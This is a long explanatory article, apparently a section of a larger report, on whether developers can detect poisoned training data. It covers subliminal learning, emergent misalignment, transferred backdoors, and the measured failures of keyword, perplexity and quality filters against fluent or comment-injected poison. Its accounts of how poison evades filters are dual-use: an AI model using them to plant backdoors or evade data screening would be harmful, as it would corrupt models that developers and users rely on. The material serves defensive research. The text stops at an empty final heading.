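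Carelessness also produces mismatches. If one column of a spreadsheet slips down a row, every instruction below that point gets the wrong response. Programmers sometimes change a function without updating its description, so Improta and colleagues checked a sample of their pairs by hand for incorrect or outdated descriptions. Accidents tend to produce many unrelated mismatches, whereas a poisoner needs the same one repeatedly. But a reviewer who sees only one example cannot tell whether the mismatch recurs.

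Odd characters are easier to check for. Some characters take up no space on the screen, and some letters from different alphabets look the same, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a". A person may see no difference, but the model receives different tokens, so these characters could act as a trigger. Web pages can also contain passages that visitors don't see. According to NYU Langone, Alber's team showed that fake articles could be hidden this way and still end up in training data.

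Software can find odd characters by comparing character codes, and hidden passages by comparing a page's extracted text with what a browser displays. Most of what it finds will be harmless. Persian, several Indian scripts and many emoji use invisible joining characters, so deleting every document that contains an invisible character would remove much of the Persian in the corpus. Converting a PDF to text also often leaves stray invisible characters behind. Mathematicians and physicists mix Greek letters with Latin ones. Web designers hide menus until someone opens them, and add hidden labels for software that reads pages aloud to blind people.

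### Patterns across many examples

Sometimes no single example contains anything odd. In a hypothetical fine-tuning dataset of 1,000,000 examples, the phrase "before the weekend" appears in 400 instructions, and 1% of all responses end with a rhyme. If the phrase and the rhymes were unrelated, about 4 of the responses to those 400 instructions would end with a rhyme, but 300 do.

Lift is the number of joint cases observed divided by the number that chance predicts, which here is 300 / 4 = 75. The same calculation with probabilities is:

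lift = P(phrase and rhyme) / (P(phrase) × P(rhyme)) = 0.0003 / (0.0004 × 0.01) = 75

Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of lift, usually to base 2, so here it is about 6.2. It is zero when two things are unrelated and negative when they occur together less often than they would by chance. Each increase of 1 means the lift has doubled.

An editor who opened any of the 300 examples would find a reasonable request and a helpful answer that ends with a rhyme. The rhyme would not stand out, because 9,700 other responses have one too. Reading a random sample of 1,000 examples would not help much either, because it would contain 0.3 of these cases on average and have only about a 4% chance of containing two or more. But across all the data, a rhyme follows 75% of the requests with the phrase and fewer than 1% of the others, so a model trained on it could learn a backdoor.

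High lift is weak evidence when the counts are small. If a phrase appears only once in the dataset and the response happens to end with a rhyme, its lift is 100. A million examples contain many phrases that appear only once, and about 1% of them would get this score by luck, so statistical detectors that search every phrase have to allow for this. The example above has a lower lift but is stronger evidence, because luck can't explain 300 cases where chance predicts 4.

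The association could still have an innocent explanation. Ordinary language is full of strong associations, such as "once upon a time" with stories and "checkmate" with chess. The 300 rhymes might come from one contributor who wrote most of the weekend requests. Lift measures how strongly two things go together, so a person still has to judge whether there is a good reason for the link.

Testing the suspect examples separately might not reveal whether they are poisoned. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) used an ordinary first name as a trigger and found that poisoned examples with little effect on their own could create a backdoor when mixed with similar clean data.

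A consistent bias towards one name is harder to measure than an association. Suppose 1,000 examples recommend a tea, and 350 of them put Marrowby first. We could calculate that 4 rhymes would be expected by chance, but we can't calculate how often a dataset should recommend Marrowby in the same way. The brand may be popular, or its customers may be unusually keen to write about it. A developer could compare the figure with one from an older dataset, but a rise might only mean that the tea had become fashionable.

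Many reworded copies of one claim can mean that someone used a language model to produce them, but also that newspapers rewrote the same agency report or that the claim is true and well known. Code is especially repetitive. Yan and colleagues found that clean models often produce nearly identical fragments, such as lists of the months, in answer to different prompts. Some developers also make reworded copies on purpose, as Rezakhani and colleagues did when they had a language model write five versions of each request to make their dataset more varied. A search for reworded copies would flag their data, although they were working on a defence.

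### The record of origin

Provenance can reveal signs that are not in the text at all.

| Sign | What a defender might see | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Burst in time | Hundreds of pages on a minor subject appear within days | News breaks, or a site moves and all its pages get a new date |
| New accounts | Most contributors joined just before they posted | A new forum or a university course brings in beginners |
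| Shared template | Supposedly independent sites use the same layout and headings | They use the same publishing software or reprint the same material |
| Changed file | A dataset no longer matches an earlier copy | The maintainer corrected errors or saved it in another format |

Many datasets lack the information needed for these checks. The record for a web page may include its address and the date of the crawl, but not who wrote the text or when. Even a correct address can mislead when an attacker posts in a reputable site's comment section, which Graf and colleagues call third-party content injection, because the record identifies the site but not the commenter. Popularity figures can also be misleading, since Yan and colleagues include people who inflate those of a code repository among likely attackers.

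Even an incomplete record can help a developer decide what to check first. Artsi and colleagues report that about 27.4% of the medical concepts in the dataset Alber's team used came from unmoderated web sources. A developer who can afford expert review of only a small part of the data could sensibly start with those sources.

Several signs together are stronger evidence than one, but they can still have an innocent cause. When Marrowby launches a new tea, its agency might open new accounts, send the same press release to hundreds of sites and have everything published within a week. Since a poisoning campaign could leave the same record, the developer would have to go back to the text and ask why so many of the articles were about lighthouses.

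## Can data that looks harmless change a model's behaviour?

Rereading the training data helps only if the text contains something a reader can notice. A reader who compares enough of the lighthouse articles will notice the tea. But two findings from 2025 show that training can change a model's behaviour even when the data contains no mention of that behaviour. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's writing on an unrelated subject. In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad example leads a model to give harmful answers on subjects the examples didn't cover.

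### A love of owls, learned from numbers

Developers often use distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher). In July 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an odd side effect. In a system prompt (an instruction that comes before the user's messages), they told a teacher that it loved owls. They then asked it to continue lists of numbers and discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers. After fine-tuning on the remaining lists, a student was much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal, although it had never been given the system prompt. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the effect also occurs with code and step-by-step reasoning.

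The strength of the effect varies a great deal. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, with 10,000 lists of numbers for each animal. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of all the model's parameters. With the best add-on size, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. Preferences for owls and eagles also transferred, but a preference for dolphins did not. When the team tested the wolf student without the system prompt it had seen in training, only 12.9% of its answers mentioned wolves.

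A person reading the lists would see only numbers. Cloud's team asked some language models to identify the trait from the data, and the models could not, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026). *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in all eight of the other fine-tuning tasks it tested, so the effect isn't limited to lists of numbers.

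A backdoor can also pass from one model to another through number lists, at least in part. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students, trained only on number lists, answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with such names and on none of the others. The rate ranged from 15.0% to 38.8% across three students.

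### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud's team explained the effect with a short mathematical argument. Suppose that the teacher and the student start with the same parameters, and that learning to love owls moves the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. On the number prompts, the teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output changes when each parameter changes. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its parameters move by about

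η JᵀJΔ

where η is the learning rate. To see whether this step points the same way as the teacher's move, we multiply the two together:

Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η |JΔ|²

A squared length can't be negative, so the training step never moves the student away from the teacher. If the two models' outputs differ at all on the number prompts, the step moves the student at least slightly in the direction that produced the teacher's preference for owls.

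A toy model with two parameters, a and b, shows why the teacher and student need to match. Its output on number prompts is a + b, and b alone sets its preference for owls. Both parameters start at 0. Training the teacher to prefer owls moves it to a = 0, b = 1, so its output on number prompts becomes 1. The student trains to match that output, and because a and b affect it equally, both rise to 0.5. The student now has half the teacher's preference for owls. But a student of a different design, with an output of a − b, reaches 1 by moving to a = 0.5, b = −0.5, so its preference for owls falls.

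The proof covers only one small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the proof does not guarantee that later steps stay aligned, especially once the teacher has moved far from the starting point. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested this on a small network from Cloud's study. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student saw only random noise and learned to copy three spare outputs of the teacher that did not stand for any digit. It could then recognise 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing. The student's steps pointed slightly towards better digit recognition 78% of the time. When the researchers removed the part of each step that pointed that way, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still copied the spare outputs just as well.

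In Cloud's experiments, the owl preference did not pass between models with different bases, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues found the same limit for a skill. They trained a teacher model to count letters, then trained students on its answers to unrelated requests. A student with the same base as the teacher improved from 27.3% to 59.8% on letter counting. A student with a different base scored 9.5%, close to the control's 9.3%.

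However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer between different models. They used small models from two open families, Pythia and OLMo, and counted how often a student was more likely than every control student to name the teacher's animal.

| What the teacher and student had in common | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
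|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The last column leaves out failed runs, so the typical effect between different models is smaller than the values shown. The effect can occur without a shared base, but it is then usually weak or absent.

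### Narrow training, broad harm

The second finding involves training data that is visibly bad, but only in one respect. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies insecure code without a warning. The model then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice when asked about other subjects. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the well-known 20% rate of such answers comes from eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

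Betley's team also ran two controls, which *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The code in the second control was just as unsafe, so the model seems to have learned from what the code implied about the assistant, which is malicious if it slips flaws into a stranger's program but helpful if it writes them for a security class.

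Later work suggests that the educational control can also cause misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational examples gave misaligned answers when the test prompt also described the task as educational. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open models in which the educational version produced significantly more misalignment than no training.

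Attempts to repeat the main result have also had mixed success. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but it appeared in both training runs for only two of 12 open models. Those two were the only ones of the 12 with both assistant training and more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment scores after insecure-code training in all four models tested. These were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two very large Qwen models, so the two studies are compatible. The training data matters as well as model size. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work in which a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code, but a rate of about 42% after training on bad medical advice.

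They also found that the harm appeared late in training, after the model had mostly learned to write insecure code. In five of the seven runs where the harm appeared, stopping training early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. This is useful to a developer who wants the skill and doesn't know the data is harmful, but the developer has to know when to stop.

All these percentages depend on how a judge scores the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites a study in which changing the judge, or just the judge's threshold, substantially changed the rate for the same answers.

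### Harmless facts that add up to a person

A scanner might catch some of the insecure code, but it would find nothing in the data that Betley, Cocola and colleagues used in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025). They trained a model on 90 harmless details that fit Hitler's life, none of which identifies him by itself, and the model took on his persona and gave harmful answers on other subjects. In another experiment, they trained a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

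*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) gave models short facts about historical figures and measured how far the models then favoured those figures' views. In one test, facts about a figure shifted models towards that figure's views by 0.88 on the study's scale, while facts about other figures shifted them by 0.67. This suggests that biographical detail of any kind pushes a model towards older views, and that the identity of the person adds a smaller amount.

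### Two theories from 2026

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a theory meant to cover both findings. It rests on a regularity called log-linearity, which holds approximately in many language models:

log Pr[r | s, p] ≈ ψ(p, r) · φ(s)

The left side is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives response r to prompt p under system prompt s. On the right are two lists of roughly 10,000 numbers each. One depends only on the system prompt and the other only on the prompt and response, and multiplying them item by item and adding up the results gives the log probability. Subtracting the value for an empty system prompt, ∅, shows how much the system prompt changes it:

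log Pr[r | s, p] − log Pr[r | p] ≈ ψ(p, r) · (φ(s) − φ(∅))

If s is "you love owls" and the result is positive, the response is slightly more typical of an owl lover, even if it is only a list of numbers. Training on it pushes the model slightly towards loving owls. Suppose each of 10,000 examples pushes the model by 0.01, either towards owls or away from them. In a random collection, the pushes mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 1 in either direction. If an owl-loving teacher wrote the examples and every push is towards owls, the total is 100, even though each example contributes only 0.01.

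The theory predicts that ordinary data can have such effects if the examples, taken together, happen to favour one behaviour. To test this, the team selected English-only examples from a real dataset of preferred and rejected answers. Models trained on the selection began to reply in another language. Other selections gave models a favourite animal or a malicious persona. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirmed that such selections strengthen the chosen trait more than random ones do.

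Blank and colleagues looked inside the models instead. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that, when added to a model's internal activity, shifts its behaviour. They calculated the teacher's vector as an average over many prompts x:

v = average of [h(trait prompt + x) − h(neutral prompt + x)]

Here h is the model's internal activity. The researchers calculated the student's vector in the same way, by comparing the student's activity before and after fine-tuning, and the two vectors pointed in similar directions. Adding the student's vector to an untrained model reproduced much of the preference, and cancelling it in the student removed more than half of the preference. When the researchers cancelled the teacher's vector as it generated numbers, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the trait. In this account, the student learns to behave as if a steering vector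 were being added to its activity.

Both theories treat a trait as a direction and training as a push along it, but they differ on how much of that direction different models share. Log-linearity assumes that the numbers describing a prompt and response are roughly the same in every model, so the effect should transfer between models, as it did with Aden-Ali's selections. Blank's team argues that some effects of a steering vector make sense in any model, while others are quirks of one model. Filtering out everything related to the trait leaves only the quirks, which another model doesn't share. The difference in data may explain the conflict, since Aden-Ali's team used ordinary prose, which keeps some meaning that all models can pick up, whereas lists of numbers have almost none.

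Hadley and Gultepe's experiments support the idea of quirks. They added random noise to the weights of a model that served as both teacher and student, and the change in animal preference became 1.9 times larger in one model and 1.3 times larger in another. If the numbers had carried a faint meaning, the noise should have weakened the effect.

But Hadley and Gultepe's results also challenge the steering account. Students learned a recognisable steering vector when the teacher's preference came from a steering vector, but not when it came from a system prompt, which is the case Blank's team set out to explain. The two studies used different models, and Hadley and Gultepe built their vectors from questions about animals instead of from the system prompt, so they may have been looking for the wrong vector. That can't fully explain the result, because they also failed to train a new vector on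 the prompted teachers' numbers.

A single vector also seems too simple to capture a skill. In the letter-counting experiment, the best vector raised accuracy to 48.8%, compared with 59.8% for the best student. On counts higher than any in the teacher's training data, accuracy was 0% with the vector and 11.1% for the student.

*Follow the Gradient* cites work on emergent misalignment in which different kinds of narrow bad training led to a shared internal direction for general misbehaviour. According to that work, models learn this broad change more easily than a narrow rule such as "write insecure code". Syla and Li (2026), in notes on a lecture by one of Aden-Ali's co-authors, similarly describe insecure code as pushing the model in a generally malicious direction. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the question as open because supporters of each account have tested it on different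 data and models.

### Accidents and attacks

An attacker could exploit either effect, but both can also occur without one. Suppose a developer's chatbot favours Marrowby tea because of a successful newspaper campaign. The developer asks it to write 50,000 arithmetic exercises and uses them to train a new version from the same base model. The new version may also favour Marrowby, even though no exercise mentions tea and nobody at the tea company knows that its data is being used. Similarly, someone collecting code can gather thousands of programs that are insecure by accident.

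A detector that looks for hidden intent would miss both cases, because nobody is hiding anything. For the exercises, the useful provenance is which model wrote them and whether it shares a base model with the student. Researchers are also trying to screen data by measuring how strongly it pushes a model along the direction associated with a known trait.

### How strong are the effects in mixed data?

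Real fine-tuning sets combine material from many sources, which can make emergent misalignment harder to see without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. When a system prompt asked for answers in a code-like format, the rates with only 20% insecure code were 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. Some misalignment still appeared with 5% insecure code.

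The result is close to a backdoor, although nobody chose the trigger. The model learned to misbehave in settings that resemble the bad part of its training data. The team trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) likewise found that misalignment spreads most strongly to prompts with the same kind of task as the training data.

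Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary conversations could pass the standard questions but still misbehave when a prompt resembled code. This fits the earlier evidence that training on clean data works best on behaviour the data directly contradicts, since ordinary conversations rarely look like code.

Harmful training data can misalign a model even when it is diluted with other data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), models trained on harmful data about finance, medicine and sport remained measurably misaligned when unrelated chat was mixed in. The effect also depends on which bad examples are used. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one selected 5% of the bad data produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while training on a different 5% produced only 20%. Two filters that each removed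 95% of the bad examples could therefore lead to very different rates of misalignment.

There is much less evidence on subliminal learning in mixed data. In most experiments, a single teacher model generated the student's entire fine-tuning set. The signal is also easy to damage. Hadley and Gultepe cite studies in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed it. Nief and colleagues consider the effect a fragile by-product of LoRA, because it disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when training all parameters, but in a model with only 160 million of them.

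Subliminal learning also takes a lot of text. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, note that published demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples, far more than the 250 documents needed for the gibberish backdoor. They found that most of the data is needed to average out the randomness in the teacher's choice of each number. When the student was given the teacher's probability for every possible next token, a few hundred lists were enough to recover the teacher's steering vector almost exactly. The French backdoor took 90,000 lists with the teacher's probabilities, but 4.5 million with the numbers alone, and the rate then peaked at 17.0%.

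A dataset published online usually contains only the text, while a developer distilling its own model can also use the model's probabilities. This suggests that subliminal learning is a greater risk as an accident inside a company than as an attack through a public dataset. Dubiński and colleagues say they have not established how much subliminal learning matters in commercial training, where datasets are larger and more varied. They add that such datasets may also contain material related to the trait, which could strengthen the transfer.

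## Why do keyword and quality filters miss poisoned text?

Developers throw away most of the web text they collect. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a typical pipeline. The team started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, removed about 85% of them with simple rules, and had 9.7 billion left after removing duplicates. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes similar steps for FineWeb, a widely used public corpus. These filters remove text that is short, garbled, repetitive or badly written, so they could miss a few hundred poisoned documents like Marrowby's lighthouse articles, which have none of these flaws.

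### Lists of addresses and words

The check that needs the least computation looks only at a page's address. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million domains, combined with a score for suspicious words in the address. The address filter in *Olmo 3* removed 0.9% of documents. A blocklist stops poison on known spam and pornography sites. It could also stop Poison Fountain's own pages once somebody adds their address, but not the copies that other websites pass on to crawlers. It misses unreported new sites and poisoned comments on respectable sites.

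A keyword filter removes text that contains listed words. C4, a corpus built from a 2019 Common Crawl snapshot, leaves out every page that contains a word from a list of obscenities. A filter like this can stop poison that contains slurs or a trigger string that defenders already know, but it can't stop a trigger made of ordinary words, because blocking a word like "lighthouse" would also remove every harmless page that uses it.

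*Anti-AI in the Wild* tested whether defenders could build a blocklist from poison they had already collected, using 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain. Each error that reviewers had confirmed appeared in only one response, because the service generates new text for each request. The phrases that recurred were harmless, such as licence notices. The paper also tested flagging names in a program if they were missing from a reference collection of real code, but this flagged 61.5% of genuine names.

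### Rules about the form of a page

The next filters work by counting features of the text. In the *Olmo 3* pipeline, limits on length removed 40% of the original documents, rules about symbols removed 22%, and rules against internal repetition removed 13%. Other rules delete lines that contain stock phrases such as "items in cart". These rules stop pages of random characters, bare lists of search terms, and one sentence repeated a hundred times.

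Keyword and quality filters work well on some machine-made junk. *Anti-AI in the Wild* tested filters on the output of crawler tarpits, programs that trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. A standard set of rules about a page's form accepted 98% of real web text but only 36% of the output of Iocaine, a tarpit whose pages are mostly titles and links. But nearly all the output of another tarpit, Nepenthes, passed the same rules. Nepenthes strings words together according to how often they follow one another in real prose, so its nonsense has normal word lengths and punctuation. Later filters removed most of the Nepenthes text. In another test, changing one detail of a tarpit page's formatting raised its survival rate in FineWeb's pipeline from 16% to 92%.

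The researchers also ran Poison Fountain's text through copies of the pipelines for three public corpora. FineWeb's kept 13.0% of it and C4's kept 50.8%. DCLM's kept 0.1%, but it also kept only 0.2% of ordinary crawled pages. A single rule, that most words must contain a letter, accounted for 97% of the removals, so the low figures don't show that the pipelines detected the poisoning. FineWeb's pipeline also kept just 0.3% of genuine technical documentation, the style that most of Poison Fountain's text imitates. Reviewers found errors in 70% of a sample of the poisoned texts, and in 23 of the 27 sampled texts that FineWeb's pipeline kept.

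Filters for program code have the same weakness. The pipeline of the coding model StarCoder2 checks features like line length and the share of letters and digits in a file. It kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. About two-thirds of the poisoned files contained errors, both before and after filtering.

### Language identification and duplicates

A language filter estimates the probability that a page is in the language the developer wants. FineWeb's threshold for English is 0.65, which about 40% of Common Crawl documents reach, according to *FineWeb2* (2025). Language filters stop poison in other languages and much text that isn't in any language. The one in DCLM's pipeline removed 94% of Iocaine's output. But they can pass English sentences that make no sense. *Anti-AI in the Wild* found 36 Nepenthes pages in two of the crawls behind FineWeb. One of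 those pages reached the released corpus, after the language filter scored its nonsense at 0.985.

Removing duplicates limits an attacker who relies on copying. The *Olmo 3* team first removed exact copies, then near copies. To find near copies, it divided each document into overlapping sequences of five tokens and looked for pairs with a high Jaccard similarity:

similarity = sequences in both documents / distinct sequences in either document

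Suppose Marrowby's agent posts one article twice with different opening paragraphs. Each version has 900 sequences, and they share 800. Together they contain 1,000 distinct sequences, so their similarity is 800 / 1,000 = 0.8. That meets the team's threshold, so the team keeps only one version. Two articles written separately about different lighthouses might share a few dozen sequences, so their similarity would be close to zero.

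A third step removed repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, roughly 80 words, so it would not catch a short comment posted on many pages. Among near copies, the team kept the one crawled most recently, so if a page gained a poisoned comment between two crawls, the version with the comment would replace the clean one.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* shows that the amount of duplication depends on how the text was produced. Common Crawl had captured one blogger's home-made tarpit 179 times, but only 55 of those pages were distinct. All 14 captures of Poison Fountain were distinct.

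### Perplexity

Perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, can screen training data as well as a model's output. If a language model gave the actual tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

For a text of four tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. This means that, on average, each token was as hard for the model to predict as a choice between four equally likely options. If someone inserts a meaningless word with a probability of 1/131,072 and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to 32.

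ONION, a detector from 2021, uses this effect to find odd trigger words. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) explains that ONION deletes each token in turn and measures how much the perplexity changes. The perplexity of a whole document is much less sensitive to a single word. In a text of 1,000 tokens with a perplexity of 4, the same meaningless word would raise the perplexity only to about 4.04.

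Corpus builders also use perplexity to filter text for quality. *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019) scored web text with small language models trained on Wikipedia articles and selected text that resembled high-quality sources. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) used these models to discard badly scanned documents, keeping French passages with a perplexity between 10 and 1,000. The upper limit would also remove poison that is entirely gibberish.

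Language models tend to write predictable text, so the fluent poison they produce can score better than human writing on perplexity, where lower is better. The median perplexity of Poison Fountain's text was 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), biased responses had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for clean ones.

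A filter that removes high-scoring examples can then do worse than chance. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports that a threshold strict enough to catch 15% of poisoned examples also flagged 18% of clean ones. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), a filter with a false positive rate of 5% caught at most 2.8% of poisoned examples, less than flagging 5% of all examples at random would have caught.

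*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* suggests that flagging unusually low scores might help. That could work on a dataset written entirely by people, but in most fine-tuning sets it would probably also remove a lot of clear, simple writing and the machine-written examples that developers add on purpose.

### Trained quality classifiers

A quality classifier learns from examples of good and bad text. *Olmo 3* used plain-language explanations and conversations with chatbots as the good examples, and a sample of general web text as the bad ones. A high score therefore means that a page resembles a helpful answer more than it resembles a typical web page.

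Quality filters can catch poisoned text that wasn't written to look natural. *Winter Soldier* (2025) ran an NVIDIA quality classifier on its own poisoned samples, and the classifier rated all of them as low quality.

Fluent poison often scores well on quality classifiers. When *Anti-AI in the Wild* applied DCLM's classifier directly, 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text scored above the threshold for keeping a document, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl. A stricter threshold might therefore remove real pages faster than poison. The classifier seems to respond more to vocabulary than to meaning, since it also passed 90% of Iocaine's strings of words and links, although earlier filters would have removed them.

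A high score from a quality filter can even increase the poison's influence. The *Olmo 3* team sorted its documents by topic and quality, then repeated some of the higher-quality ones in the training data. A poisoned document that scored well could therefore appear several times.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* tested the filters on poisoned examples from three published research attacks, along with the clean original of each example. The pass rates of poisoned and clean text never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some tests the poisoned text passed more often.

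Developers also use quality scores to choose fine-tuning data. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that this selection removes many openly harmful examples but can keep well-written ones that weaken a model's safety training. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three detectors of unusual text and an LLM judge that rated quality. Most of the set-ups found no poison, and the best had an F1 score of 0.378.

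### From a comment box to the corpus

Graf and colleagues measured how much poison would get through a whole pipeline if an attacker posted it as comments on other people's websites. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced the comments in saved copies with short questions and answers that favoured one brand, then ran the pages through the filters from the Olmo 3 project. The table applies their rates to a million crawled pages.

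| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left from 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,446 |
| Page passes the address and form rules | 28.8% | 7,040 |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 2,844 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,340 |

The last three rates multiply to about 5.5%, and all five to about 0.13%. A filter for duplicate documents made no difference.

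Most of these losses had little to do with the poison. A page in Polish fails the English filter whatever its comments contain. When the team left the original comments in place, 7.2% of the pages passed the last three stages, and the team did not consider the difference from 5.5% significant. The filters score whole documents, so they usually keep or remove a comment of about 40 words along with the article above it. Developers built these filters to judge quality, so they let fluent poison through as they do other fluent text.

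Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of pages is more than Wikipedia's share of the Olmo 3 data (0.067% of documents). But to reach 0.13%, an attacker would have to post on every page with a comment section, and many sites would not allow it. In the team's count of comment platforms, only about 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. If those pages pass the filters at the same rate, the figure falls to about 0.03%. The estimate also covers only one pipeline, and commercial developers may use stricter ones.

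The team also compares its estimate with the 250 documents that were enough for the gibberish backdoor. At 0.13%, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into a corpus. The comparison favors the attacker, because 250 of these comments contain perhaps 12,500 tokens, about 3% as much text as the gibberish documents.

Advertisements did not work as a way to get text into training data. The team examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Almost all the slots were empty, because scripts fill them only when a browser loads the page. When the team loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the advertisements appeared in separate frames that text extraction does not reach, and none of the remaining text came from an advertiser.

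### Machine rewriting

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested whether this removes poison. They took poisoned pages that had already passed every filter, then used GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

Random characters survived rewriting in 1.2% of documents, and word-for-word repetition of a question survived in 1.0%. In examples meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, the trigger string survived 6.7% of the time and the harmful content 70.0%. Claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents. Rewriting can therefore break a backdoor that depends on an odd string, but it does much less against a false or biased claim, because a good paraphrase preserves meaning.

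### What the comments did to models

Graf and colleagues tested whether such comments affect models trained on them. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that contained known amounts of the poison. They then gave each model pairs of answers that were identical except for swapped brand names, and recorded which answer the model assigned a higher probability. Clean models favored the attacker's brand 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to that rate, before and after fine-tuning on clean conversations.

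| Parameters | Before, 0.001% poison | Before, 0.1% poison | After, 0.001% poison | After, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the poison clearly shifted the models' preferences, and at the lowest dose it affected the larger models more. Fine-tuning removed most of the shift. In the two largest models, the shift that remained was almost the same even with a hundred times more poison. The test used only 20 pairs of answers for each pair of brands, so effects of one or two points could be due to chance.

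The poison in these results was laid out as a chat transcript, which a pattern rule could easily find. Without speaker labels, the poison worked almost as well before fine-tuning, adding 18.2 points in the largest model at the highest dose. After fine-tuning, that model preferred the attacker's brand no more than the clean model did.

Even the lowest dose is large for an attacker who relies on comments. For the largest model, it is about 520,000 tokens, or some 10,000 comments. At a survival rate of 0.13%, the attacker would have to try more than seven million pages. The experiment shows that comments can get through the filters and that enough of them can bias a model before fine-tuning, but it gives little reason to expect a lasting brand preference in a finished assistant.

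### The price of stricter lists

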